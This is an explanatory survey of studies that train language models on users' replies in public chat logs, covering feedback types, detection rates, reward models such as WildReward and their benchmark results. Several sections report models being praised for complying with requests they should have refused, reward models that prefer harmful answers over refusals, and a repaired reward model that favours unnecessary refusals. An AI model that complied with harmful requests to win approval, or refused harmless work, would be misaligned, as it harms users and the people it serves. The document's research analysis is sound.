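OpenAI does something close to this in its tests for factual errors. One test set consists of conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, which is a more specific complaint than a thumbs-down. New models answer the same prompts, and a language model with web access checks their claims. On this set, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. A user who flags a true statement out of annoyance adds a useless test item but doesn't train the model to retract the statement.

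## Finding feedback in users' replies: two studies of public chat logs

Replying that a statement is wrong is easier for a user than finding a button to flag it. Such replies are verbal feedback, and conversation logs contain them even if the product has no rating buttons. Companies can search their own logs, but outside researchers mostly rely on two public collections of about a million conversations each, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. These researchers disagree about how often users give feedback in the collections and whether it is worth training on.

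### Who wrote the conversations

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a free website where anyone could chat with 25 language models without registering. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two anonymous ones, or pick two to compare. The log covers April to August 2023 and about 210,000 IP addresses. Roughly half of the conversations were with the site's default, a small open model called Vicuna-13B. According to Zheng and colleagues, most users were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, so a reply such as "wrong, try again" may be part of a test rather than a sign that the user needed the answer.

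WildChat's users had a more ordinary motive, free access to models that normally cost money. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues ran a GPT-3.5 chatbot and a GPT-4 chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, from April 2023 to May 2024. The GPT-3.5 chatbot handled 76% of the conversations. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of the opening prompts asked for help with writing. Prompts were about four times as long as in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which also suggests real tasks. But Zhao and colleagues suspect that many users worked in IT or came from Reddit communities that shared the link. Anonymity may also have attracted people with requests they would not make under their own name. Toxicity classifiers flagged more than 10% of users' messages.

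Visitors to the LMSYS site accepted terms of use that allowed the team to release their conversations, while WildChat's users agreed to a page about collection, use and sharing, and then had to confirm in a separate pop-up that their data could be published. WildChat's procedure is better because people often accept terms of use without reading them. Both teams tried to remove personal information. Neither service had accounts, so researchers can't go back and ask users what they meant.

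Newer public data are scarce. A larger release of WildChat covers conversations up to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only those from before September 2024, because later data contain huge spikes in traffic that are mostly not conversation. Commercial providers have far more data, but Zheng and colleagues note that they often keep it private for competitive reasons.

### Five types of feedback

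Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback that users gave without being asked. One of them read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had more than one turn. Excluding offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 cases of feedback. The examples in the table are invented replies from the user who has to give a presentation tomorrow.

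| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I have a talk tomorrow and I'm panicking. How do I calm down?" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted help with my nerves, not my slides." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for something the answer should have included | "Which points should I practise?" | 24 |
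| Approval | "Thank you, that helps." | 9 |

These types of feedback differ in how useful they are for training. A correction contains information about what a better answer would look like, while "that's wrong" only marks the answer as bad. When a user repeats a request, the two answers could form a preference pair without an annotator, as long as the second is better than the first.

The fourth type, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues call asking for clarification, is the hardest to separate from ordinary conversation. In one case, a user asked a model how it worked, got a general description, and then asked whether they could make one on their own computer. The description may have lacked something, or the user may have moved on to a new question. When a second person labelled part of the sample, the two annotators agreed on whether a passage was feedback with a kappa of 0.65. Where both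 saw feedback, they chose the same type 79% of the time.

Only 9 of the 101 cases were approval. Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain that users gain little from thanking a model, which is much the same explanation Nam and colleagues gave for Google's developers.

### 174,000 samples and an easy opponent

Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched the whole log by giving the open model Mixtral-8x7B a description of the five types and asking it to copy out every passage that matched. In the conversations labelled by hand, it marked 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, a precision of 43%. Its recall, the share of the 101 real cases that it found, was 58%. This differs slightly from 58 of 101, which is 57%, because the paper's figure comes from repeated resampling.

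About 334,000 of the million conversations had more than one turn. Mixtral extracted 173,859 samples from them, with about 15 complaints for every approval. At 43% precision, about 75,000 of these samples would be correct. Some of the apparent errors are debatable, though, such as the question about making a model at home.

The team then fine-tuned three models on about 8,400 answers that users had approved of. They further trained the largest, Mistral-7B, with KTO, adding answers that users had called wrong. GPT-4 preferred the final model's answers to those of the original Mistral-7B in 79% of comparisons.

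However, the original model was easy to beat because it had only learned to continue text, so almost any training on conversations should have made it a better chatbot. To test this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained another copy on randomly chosen conversations as a control, and GPT-4 preferred that copy to the original 75% of the time. Training on answers that users approved of raised the figure to 78%, and adding the complaints raised it to 79%. The benefit of feedback was larger when two open reward models were used as judges, with the final model 7 and 10 points ahead of the control. A human judge compared 100 pairs of answers and preferred the model trained on approved answers 77% of the time, but did not judge the control. The feedback probably helped, but much less than the 79% suggests.

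### Labelling every reply

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, retested the idea with more careful labels. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 when they also separated approval from complaints, and 0.60 on the full set of types. People can thus recognise verbal feedback fairly reliably, though they often disagree about its type.

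Automatic detection was much worse. Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On the densely labelled conversations, it had a precision of 61% and a recall of 36%, so it missed nearly two thirds of the feedback. It classified 42% of all messages correctly. According to the paper's error rates, 67% of the messages in this test contained feedback, so labelling every message as feedback would have been more accurate. The older prompt had higher precision (76%) but even lower recall (27%).

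Finding obvious complaints is easier. Low recall is tolerable if a developer needs only a few thousand clear examples, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how often users complain, or who treats a message without detected feedback as a sign of satisfaction.

### From 4% of conversations to nearly every message

Published estimates of how often users give verbal feedback differ widely. Sharma and colleagues write that only 3.9% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contain any. They credit the figure to *WildFeedback* (2024), in which Shi, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft and several universities searched WildChat. *WildFeedback* itself reports 12.8%, because it counts only conversations with more than one turn.

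| Who counted | Sample | Unit | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, crediting *WildFeedback* | 1.02 million WildChat conversations | Conversations | 3.9% |
| Shi and colleagues, by GPT-4o | 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations | Conversations | 12.8% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by hand | 223 multi-turn LMSYS conversations | Conversations | 35% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by Mixtral | 334,319 multi-turn LMSYS conversations | Conversations | 34% |
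| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by Mixtral | First 1,000 multi-turn WildChat conversations | Conversations | 49% |
| Liu and colleagues, by hand | 34 WildChat conversations | Second user messages | 88% |
| Liu and colleagues, by hand | 34 WildChat conversations | Fifth and later user messages | 99% |

Some of the gap depends on whether a percentage covers all conversations or only multi-turn ones. About 59% of WildChat conversations and 67% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M end after one question and one answer, so they can't contain a reply to the answer. Mixtral found feedback in 34% of the multi-turn LMSYS conversations, which is less than 12% of the whole log. This difference doesn't explain the 3.9%, though. The conversations that Shi and colleagues counted would make up at most 1.9% of 1.02 million, so Sharma and colleagues must be using a different count.

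The difference in units also doesn't explain why Mixtral found feedback in 49% of multi-turn WildChat conversations and GPT-4o in only 12.8%. The studies define feedback differently, but neither definition is simply narrower. Shi and colleagues used nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, including some that the five types leave out, such as joking with the model or sharing personal details. The detectors' errors probably matter more, because they push the two estimates in opposite directions. Mixtral marked about a third more passages than the human annotator did, while GPT-4o missed 52% of the messages that annotators had labelled dissatisfied.

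Liu and colleagues reached the highest figures partly because of their sample. Their LMSYS conversations were ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so they can show how much feedback such conversations contain, but not how common such conversations are. The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but there were only 34 of them. They averaged more than five follow-up messages each, so a few long conversations supplied most of the messages. People who are still writing after five turns are often trying to get something fixed. The paper's totals are also inconsistent, giving either 63% or 83% as the share of all labelled messages that contained feedback.

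The hand-labelled sample in the Microsoft study also favoured long conversations. Its 50 conversations averaged more than ten utterances, compared with about four in the full set. The published accuracy figures imply that annotators found dissatisfaction in about 30% of these utterances. GPT-4o marked only 4.4% of utterances in the full set as dissatisfied, and correcting for its known errors would raise that to about 7.6%. Long conversations contain more complaints, so a sample with too many of them overstates how common complaints are overall.

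This evidence suggests that between an eighth and a half of WildChat's multi-turn conversations contain verbal feedback, and a much smaller share of all conversations do. Even the low estimate yields plenty of data from a log of a million conversations. But this data excludes users who asked one question and left, just as thumbs ratings exclude users who don't rate answers.

### Praise for breaking the rules

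Approval is rare, and some of it is a poor guide to good behaviour. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 prompts whose answers drew approval, 1,000 whose answers drew complaints, and 1,000 random ones from each log. The prompts that led to approval were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of these conversations and found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused, some of them to encourage it to go further.

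Prompts that led to approval were of lower quality than random prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but not in WildChat. On a rubric that rewards qualities such as specificity and problem-solving, they averaged 0.18 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 0.31 for random prompts. In WildChat, the averages were 0.33 and 0.31. Many of the low-scoring LMSYS prompts were attempts to get round a model's safety training. In WildChat, users may have been thanking the model for a good answer to a demanding request.

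These comparisons rely on the automatic detector, and in the dense test only 26% of the messages it labelled as approval really were. The researchers' own reading is therefore better evidence than the small difference in average toxicity. It confirms that some users reward harmful answers on purpose, a danger Williams and colleagues had pointed out for ratings, so a system that trains on every "thank you" would learn from those users too.

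### Training on what users complained about

Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. Earlier training had mostly used complaints only to push the model away from answers that users disliked. The new method also used what users wrote in their complaints. For each complaint, GPT-4o-mini read the original request, the disliked answer and the complaint, and wrote a better answer. The researchers then used SFT to teach a smaller model to give that answer to the original request.

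GPT-4o-mini was also much stronger than most of the models in the logs, so its answers would have been better than theirs even without the complaints. The experiment therefore had two controls. In one, GPT-4o-mini answered the same requests without seeing the complaints, and in the other it answered randomly chosen requests. Each training set had 20,000 examples.

The team trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, of which only Vicuna was already a chatbot. GPT-4 graded them on MT-Bench, 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 of the longer and harder requests in WildBench, which come from the same source as WildChat. Higher scores are better on both.

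| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS: KTO on approval and complaints | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS: new answers, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: new answers, requests with complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: answers that used the complaints | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
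| WildChat: KTO on approval and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat: new answers, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat: new answers, requests with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat: answers that used the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, using the content of complaints produced the best score in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench, it did worse than both controls every time. The largest drop was for Mistral trained on WildChat, from 51.7 to 31.8. Using only whether the feedback was positive or negative, through KTO, barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score.

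A likely reason is that the training data leaves out the user's complaint. Suppose the anxious presenter asks how to prepare and then objects that there is no time for a practice run. GPT-4o-mini writes a new answer that omits the practice run. That suits this user, but the model is trained to treat it as the right response to the original question, which didn't mention time. The model may learn to withhold good advice from everyone, or more generally to guess at wishes the user hasn't stated. This would do little harm on short, vague questions and more on WildBench, where the instructions are usually clear. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it.

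Their comparison of the answers supports this, since the revised answers made sense mainly in light of the complaint. When a text-only reward model was given only the original request, it scored the answer that used the complaint higher than the new answer written without it just 19% of the time for LMSYS requests and 9% for WildChat. When it was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%.

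### How much came from the stronger model

Mistral's WildBench score rose from −19 to about 50, but nearly all of this improvement also appeared when it was trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests. Most of the benefit therefore came from imitating a better model. Zheng and colleagues found something similar in 2023. They trained one copy of Llama 2 on open models' conversations that users had voted for, and another on conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, regardless of what users thought of them. The second copy scored slightly higher on MT-Bench (6.03 against 5.86), but its training set was also larger.

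In the Microsoft study, training on users' feedback worked about as well as training without it. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted and write a preferred answer, which they paired with the answer the user had disliked as the rejected one. SFT and DPO on these pairs raised the win rate of Microsoft's small Phi 3 model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 15.4% to 32.4%. But training on pairs that GPT-4o had written and ranked for an ordinary set of prompts, with no users involved, raised it to 30.5%, only about two points less. With another model, Qwen 2, the ordinary prompts gave slightly better results on two of the three benchmarks.

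Shi and colleagues included the whole earlier conversation in each training prompt, while Liu and colleagues used only the latest request. That may be why complaints did less damage in Shi and colleagues' study, since a request often makes little sense without the earlier messages. The two studies also used different models, training methods and benchmarks, so this is only a guess.

Neither team could test the case that matters most to a leading developer, which is improving its best model when it has no better one to imitate. The users in both studies were complaining about models from 2023 and early 2024, and a much better model was available to write the replacement answers. A leading developer would also be more interested in complaints about its current model, which point to failures it has not yet fixed, than in Vicuna's old mistakes.

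The logs give some evidence about that case because they contain the original models' second attempts. When the complaint was taken into account, the reward model scored the second answer higher than the first 58% of the time in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 74% of the time in WildChat, where the models were stronger. Current models should be better still at acting on a complaint. These results don't show whether models can also learn from a complaint without applying one person's objection to everyone else. Standard benchmarks are badly suited to testing this because the person who complained never sees the new answer.

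Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a checklist summarising what the user had asked for, to help it account for that user's preferences when comparing answers. With the checklist, Llama 3 trained on users' feedback beat the version trained on ordinary prompts 50.8% of the time, up from 45.5% without it. But the same kind of summary had guided the training answers, so the test favoured the method. GPT-4o's verdicts matched human annotators' only 57% of the time, and the annotators, who used the same checklists, agreed with each other 63% of the time.

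## WildReward: a reward model trained on users' replies

Logged replies cover only answers users have already seen, but many training methods need scores for new answers. In *WildReward*, Hao Peng and colleagues at Tsinghua University therefore used users' replies from WildChat to train a reward model, which can score any answer. They report that the model, trained without preference pairs, performs comparably to reward models trained on them.

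### Sorting the replies

Peng and colleagues kept WildChat's English and Chinese conversations. They removed requests that needed images, web searches or other tools, along with very short prompts and very long conversations. They sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from the rest and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, classify them. It labeled 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers then read 200 of the messages. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, and the others were relevant follow-up questions.

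To build the full dataset, gpt-oss-120b sorted replies into five levels. The examples here are invented replies from the anxious presenter.

| Level | Example | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is no help at all." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked about nerves, not slides." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "What should I wear?" | None |
| Positive engagement | "Great idea! Would it work for interviews too?" | 3 |
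| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, I feel much calmer." | 4 |

Peng and colleagues told the labelling model to choose the neutral level unless it had strong evidence for another. After correcting the labels in two ways, they dropped the cases that were still neutral, which left about 186,000 examples. Each contains the conversation so far, the latest request, the answer and a grade. The user's reply determines the grade but is not part of the input, so this is a text-only reward model.

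### Recovered positives and corrected complaints

Positive examples were scarce, so Peng and colleagues first looked for more among the neutral cases. They relabelled a neutral case as positive if its request closely resembled another within two turns whose answer the user had approved. Suppose the presenter praises a breathing exercise, asks how long to practise it, and then changes the subject without commenting on the answer. That answer was probably good too, since the presenter had just approved of a closely related one. The relabelling added about 12,310 positives, an increase of 29%.

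They checked the idea on 20 cases, and 90% supported it. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The repair also works in only one direction. A neutral reply between two complaints may come from a user who was disappointed again, but the researchers did not relabel such cases as negative.

The second repair dealt with complaints from users after a model rightly refused a dangerous request. For each complaint, gpt-oss-120b checked whether the answer was a refusal and whether the request was harmful. This step corrected 572 cases, about 0.3% of the final dataset.

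To test the repairs, Peng and colleagues retrained their smaller reward model (4 billion parameters) with one or both repairs left out. The table shows how often each version scored the right answer higher on the safety questions of RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs.

| Training data | Harmful request, refusal is right | Harmless request, helping is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both repairs | 90.4% | 72.0% |
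| Without recovered positives | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without corrected complaints | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Neither repair | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the corrected complaints, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher than the refusal more than 70% of the time. A policy trained on its scores would learn to comply with dangerous requests. Refusals tend to use nearly identical wording, which may be why a few hundred labels can change how the reward model scores all of them.

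The correction lowered accuracy on harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drop the paper does not discuss. The repaired model therefore scores an unnecessary refusal above a helpful answer more than a quarter of the time on these requests. The average of the two columns still rises from 63% to 81%, but a policy trained on these scores might refuse too much. The results may also be unstable, because leaving out the recovered positives lowered accuracy in the first column by 22 points, even though they have no obvious connection with refusals.

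The repair also doesn't address users who praise a model for breaking its rules. It checks only complaints, so a harmful answer can still get a high grade if the user replies with thanks.

### Learning from ordered grades

For each answer, the reward model estimates three probabilities: that the grade y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training treats each as a separate yes-or-no prediction and adds up the losses:

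loss = −[sum over k = 1, 2, 3 of log P(y > k) if y > k, or log(1 − P(y > k)) if not]

The score is the expected grade:

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

Suppose the three probabilities for an answer are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.7. These probabilities imply a 10% chance of grade 1, 30% of grade 2, 40% of grade 3 and 20% of grade 4, so the average grade is also 2.7.

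If the user's reply earns the answer a 3, the loss is −log(0.9) − log(0.6) − log(0.8), or about 0.84. The loss is 1.24 for a grade of 2 and 3.44 for a grade of 1, so an outright rejection corrects the model much more strongly than a grade of 2 does.

With only two grades, the sum has a single term and becomes the binary cross-entropy that Meta used for hearts. Meta's classifier does rank answers, by their predicted probability of a heart, and Meta trained policies with it. Peng and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they write that a binary classifier like Meta's can't capture the ranking of answers and so can't serve as a reward model. However, four grades do distinguish a polite correction from an angry rejection.

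The score treats the grades as equally far apart, although the loss doesn't. An answer that half of users reject and half love gets (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5, the same as an answer that draws mild corrections from half and interested questions from the other half, (2 + 3) / 2. A developer who wants to avoid angering anyone would have to look at the probability of each grade.

### Comparing scores across prompts

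WildChat normally contains one answer and one reaction for each prompt, which is enough for ordinal training but not for the Bradley-Terry loss. Ordinal training also fixes the scale, because every score must lie between 1 and 4 and is meant to predict the same grades on every prompt. Conventional reward models lack such a scale, a weakness that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also aims to fix. With comparable scores, a developer could set one minimum score for all answers.

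To test this, Peng and colleagues took 948 answers from WildChat conversations outside the training data, some with positive and some with negative user reactions. They measured how often a reward model scored a random answer with a positive reaction above a random one with a negative reaction, even when the two came from different prompts. Their model did significantly better than conventional reward models.

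That result is encouraging, but the test favoured WildReward. The test questions came from the same log as the training data and were labelled in nearly the same way, and the rival models had not been trained to predict users' reactions. Also, scores that can be used to compare users' predicted satisfaction across conversations can't necessarily be used to compare the quality of the answers. If users complain more during debugging than during small talk, an excellent bug fix may score below a mediocre joke.

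### Strong on one hard test, weaker elsewhere

The larger WildReward model has 8 billion parameters and started from Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba. The table compares its scores with the best score among the conventional reward models that Peng and colleagues tested. The last two columns show two models from Skywork-Reward-V2, a collection that Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million preference pairs. One also started from Qwen3-8B. The other, the strongest in the collection, started from Llama 3.1 and used additional pairs with corrected labels.

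| Accuracy (%) | WildReward, 8B | Best rival in the paper | Skywork-V2, same starting model | Skywork-V2, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 | 93.7 | 97.8 |
| RM-Bench Easy | 83.5 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 97.6 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 78.4 | 80.0 | 85.7 | 96.9 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 69.7 | 62.8 | 70.1 | 93.5 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 | 70.6 | 79.8 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 | 75.1 | 87.2 |
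| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 | 73.4 | 83.4 |

WildReward compares best with the other listed models on RM-Bench Hard, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, for instance because it is longer or has more formatting. WildReward's accuracy drops 14 points between Easy and Hard, while the accuracy of INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model, drops 38. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long, wrong answers, which teaches the reward model to ignore style.

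A Skywork-V2 reward model with the same starting point weakens this explanation, because it reached 70.1% on the same test using ordinary preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss. WildReward's apparent advantage may therefore come partly from starting with a newer language model than the other models in its comparison did, although Skywork-V2 used about 140 times as many training examples. *WildReward* cites the Skywork-V2 models, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2025, but leaves them out of its comparison.

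WildReward's nine-point deficit on RewardBench is less serious than it looks. Liu and colleagues found that raising a reward model's RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 does not reliably improve its results on other benchmarks. WildReward's eight-point deficit to the comparable Skywork model on the human-preference part of PPE is more troubling, because that test uses people's real choices between answers. If learning from users made WildReward better at predicting what people like, it should do better there. But even this test has limits, because existing benchmarks mostly measure correctness or usefulness for training, not whether a reward model captures the preferences of different users (*UXBench Pro*, 2026).

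Newer reward models score far higher than WildReward, which averages 77.2% on RM-Bench. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5% on RM-Bench and 82.1% on JudgeBench for its 27-billion-parameter version. Skill-RM also scored 85.0% on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, but Peng and colleagues did not report a result for WildReward on that benchmark.

### Confidence and the number of users

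A reward model is more useful if a larger gap between its scores for two answers means that its choice is more likely to be right. Peng and colleagues used half of RM-Bench Normal to fit a curve that converts WildReward's score gaps into probabilities, then tested the curve on the other half. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed accuracy by 2.76 percentage points on average. The error was 8.81 points for ArmoRM, an older reward model trained on conventional data.

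This makes it easier to divide work between the reward model and a more expensive judge. About half of the pairs had a score gap above 0.2, and WildReward was right on 87% of those. Since its overall accuracy is just under 80%, it must have been right on about 70% of the rest. A developer could send those remaining pairs to a person or a stronger model. The test does not show that an answer with a score of 2.7 earns an average grade of 2.7, because the fitted curve converts gaps between scores, not the scores themselves.

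Peng and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many distinct users as the other. The set with more users consistently produced the better reward model. They attribute this to the wider range of people giving feedback, an advantage over a small team of annotators. But more users also bring more varied requests, which could also explain the result. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to vary the number of users while keeping the mix of topics constant.

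### Using the scores to train a chat model

Peng and colleagues next used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 20,000 prompts. In the offline version, the policy generated four answers per prompt before training. In the online version, it generated eight new answers per prompt during training. WildReward scored each prompt's answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a preference pair.

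| Benchmark | Original | Offline, WildReward | Online, ArmoRM | Online, WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 83.6 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 49.6 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | 48.0 | 48.5 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.7 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 33.1 | 33.8 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
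| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 62.6 |

The online gains are substantial on the last two benchmarks, where GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. They are much less certain on MATH-500, where two points amount to ten problems. Offline training produced almost no gains. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the growing mismatch between the fixed answers and the changing policy, but the online version also had twice as many answers to choose from.

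ArmoRM is a fairly weak baseline, and the experiment did not include a run with Skywork-V2 or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. It also did not use the fact that WildReward's scores are comparable across prompts, because each DPO pair consisted of two answers to the same prompt. None of the six benchmarks tests refusals, so it is unknown whether the trained model refused harmless requests.

### How much of the signal comes from users

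A language model, not the users, graded the answers used to train WildReward, based on what users wrote in reply. As the paper says, nobody annotated preference pairs, but people checked samples, including 100 examples from the finished dataset. Some grades depend more on the model's interpretation than others. "This code doesn't run" needs little interpretation, but a follow-up question is much less clear, and the 2024 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted some follow-up questions as complaints.

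Peng and colleagues describe engagement as a sign of approval, but they instruct the labelling model, gpt-oss-120b, to require clear positive emotion and caution it that people often ask further questions when dissatisfied. If a reply shows no attitude, an optional rule lets the model act as an LLM judge and grade the answer on its own assessment, with 3 for a good answer or 1 for a poor one.

The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but the proportions suggest it may have been common. In the first sample, negative replies outnumbered positive ones by 17 to 1. In the later dataset, the ratio was only about 3 to 1 before the recovery and 2.4 to 1 after it, judging by the number of recovered positives and the 29% increase. Enthusiastic follow-up questions already counted as positive under the instructions for the first sample, so the extra category alone is unlikely to explain the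 change.

Relying on the labelling model's judgement could discard the most valuable part of the feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had language models revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, a strong LLM judge preferred that revision 34% of the time. Another LLM judged whether problems were fixed, and it agreed poorly with a human check on these conversations (a kappa of 0.24). But the same pattern appeared, less strongly, with deliberately planted errors, where agreement was much better (0.81).

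The same study suggests that many complaints are too personal for general training. A language model judged that only 48% of them would apply to everyone who made the same request. The rest were like the complaint of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Peng and colleagues removed such cases from their 948 test examples but describe no similar step for the training data, so WildReward may have learned to give low scores to good answers.

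Users' replies can help train a model even when no other model grades them. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on how its own word probabilities changed when it was shown the user's next message. After training on randomly chosen WildChat conversations, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 50.7%. The gain is small, but it can't come from a separate labelling model's preferences.

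A direct test of whether users' replies help WildReward would train three reward models on the same conversations, with gpt-oss-120b grading the answers. The grader would see the user's real reply for the first model, no reply for the second, and a reply from another conversation on a similar topic for the third. If the second model did as well as the first, the method would amount to learning from an LLM judge, with WildChat supplying only the requests and answers. The third model would show whether the reply has to be a response to the answer being graded.

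*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) reports a control of this last kind for AI agents. Training on users' reactions helped, but the gain disappeared when the researchers shifted the reactions to the wrong turn or randomised them. This result comes from a single run on a different task. For WildReward, people would also need to label the replies in the final test, because a test labelled by gpt-oss-120b would reward agreement with that model's labels.

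## Learning from users' corrections without a rating

In WildReward's training data, the reply "I asked about nerves, not slides" becomes a grade of 2. "Too long" and "too technical" might become the same grade, although each requires a different change. Several methods therefore train on the content of corrections without first converting them to ratings.

### Predicting the teacher's words

Before today's chatbots, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, trained a small question-answering bot at Facebook on people's replies to its answers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk asked it about films, the bot picked an answer from a list, and the workers responded however they liked. When the bot gave a person's name as a film's genre, one worker reminded it that the question was about genre.

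In forward prediction, which Jason Weston had proposed earlier that year, the bot learns to predict the teacher's reply:

loss = −log P(teacher's reply | question, bot's answer)

The bot estimates the probability of each answer. It then uses those estimates and the answer it gave to pick the teacher's reply from a set of candidates. It can predict a "yes" or a "no" only if the estimates favour the right answer, so training improves them. The bot uses the same estimates to answer its next question.

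The bot started with 1,000 questions whose answers were known, then collected replies to its answers to 10,000 more. The new answers had no numerical rewards, so a method that imitates rewarded answers could learn only from the original 1,000 and got 33.3% of test questions right. Forward prediction got 35.8%, and the two methods together got 43.1%. Training on numerical rewards for all 10,000 answers, without the words of the replies, got only 37.5%.

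However, forward prediction was unstable. In simulated dialogues, accuracy swung between 100% and about 30% from one round of training to the next. A bot that was nearly always right received almost no criticism, so it learned to predict the same reply to every answer. Giving equal weight to different kinds of reply solved this.

Six years later, Xu, Ung and colleagues at Meta (2022) compared several kinds of feedback on the same conversations. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, crowdworkers chatted with bots that could search the web and marked each answer good or bad. If an answer was bad, they described the problem and corrected the search query, the choice of search result or the answer itself. The table shows the share of answers that workers considered good after a bot was trained on each kind of feedback.

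| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments on what was wrong | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good and bad marks, best method | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better answers written by workers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to individual steps, such as the search | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to steps, plus good and bad marks | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Written comments helped less than simple marks with both bots, although comments contain more information. This may be because the training method, much like forward prediction, only taught the bots to reproduce the comments. Corrections worked better when they came in a form the bot could imitate, such as a better search query. But few ordinary users would give such detailed corrections after every answer, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that asking for them might drive users away. Today's language models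 can make better use of comments because they can read a complaint and revise the answer themselves.

### RLHI: turning a complaint into a preference pair

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), a method from Meta and Johns Hopkins University that uses this ability. If the anxious presenter replies "I asked about nerves, not slides", the model rewrites its answer using that reply. The rewrite becomes the chosen answer in a preference pair and the original becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on the pairs.

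The method also uses a persona, a list of up to five preferences that a language model infers from a user's past messages. The persona goes into the prompt during training, so the model learns to prefer the rewrite for a user with those tastes.

The conversations came from WildChat. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of all user messages there as retries of the same request with feedback, 4.8% as retries without feedback and 1.3% as praise. The rest were first or new requests. Jin and colleagues kept English-speaking users who had 3 to 100 conversations and gave meaningful feedback, which left 1,268 people for the rewrites.

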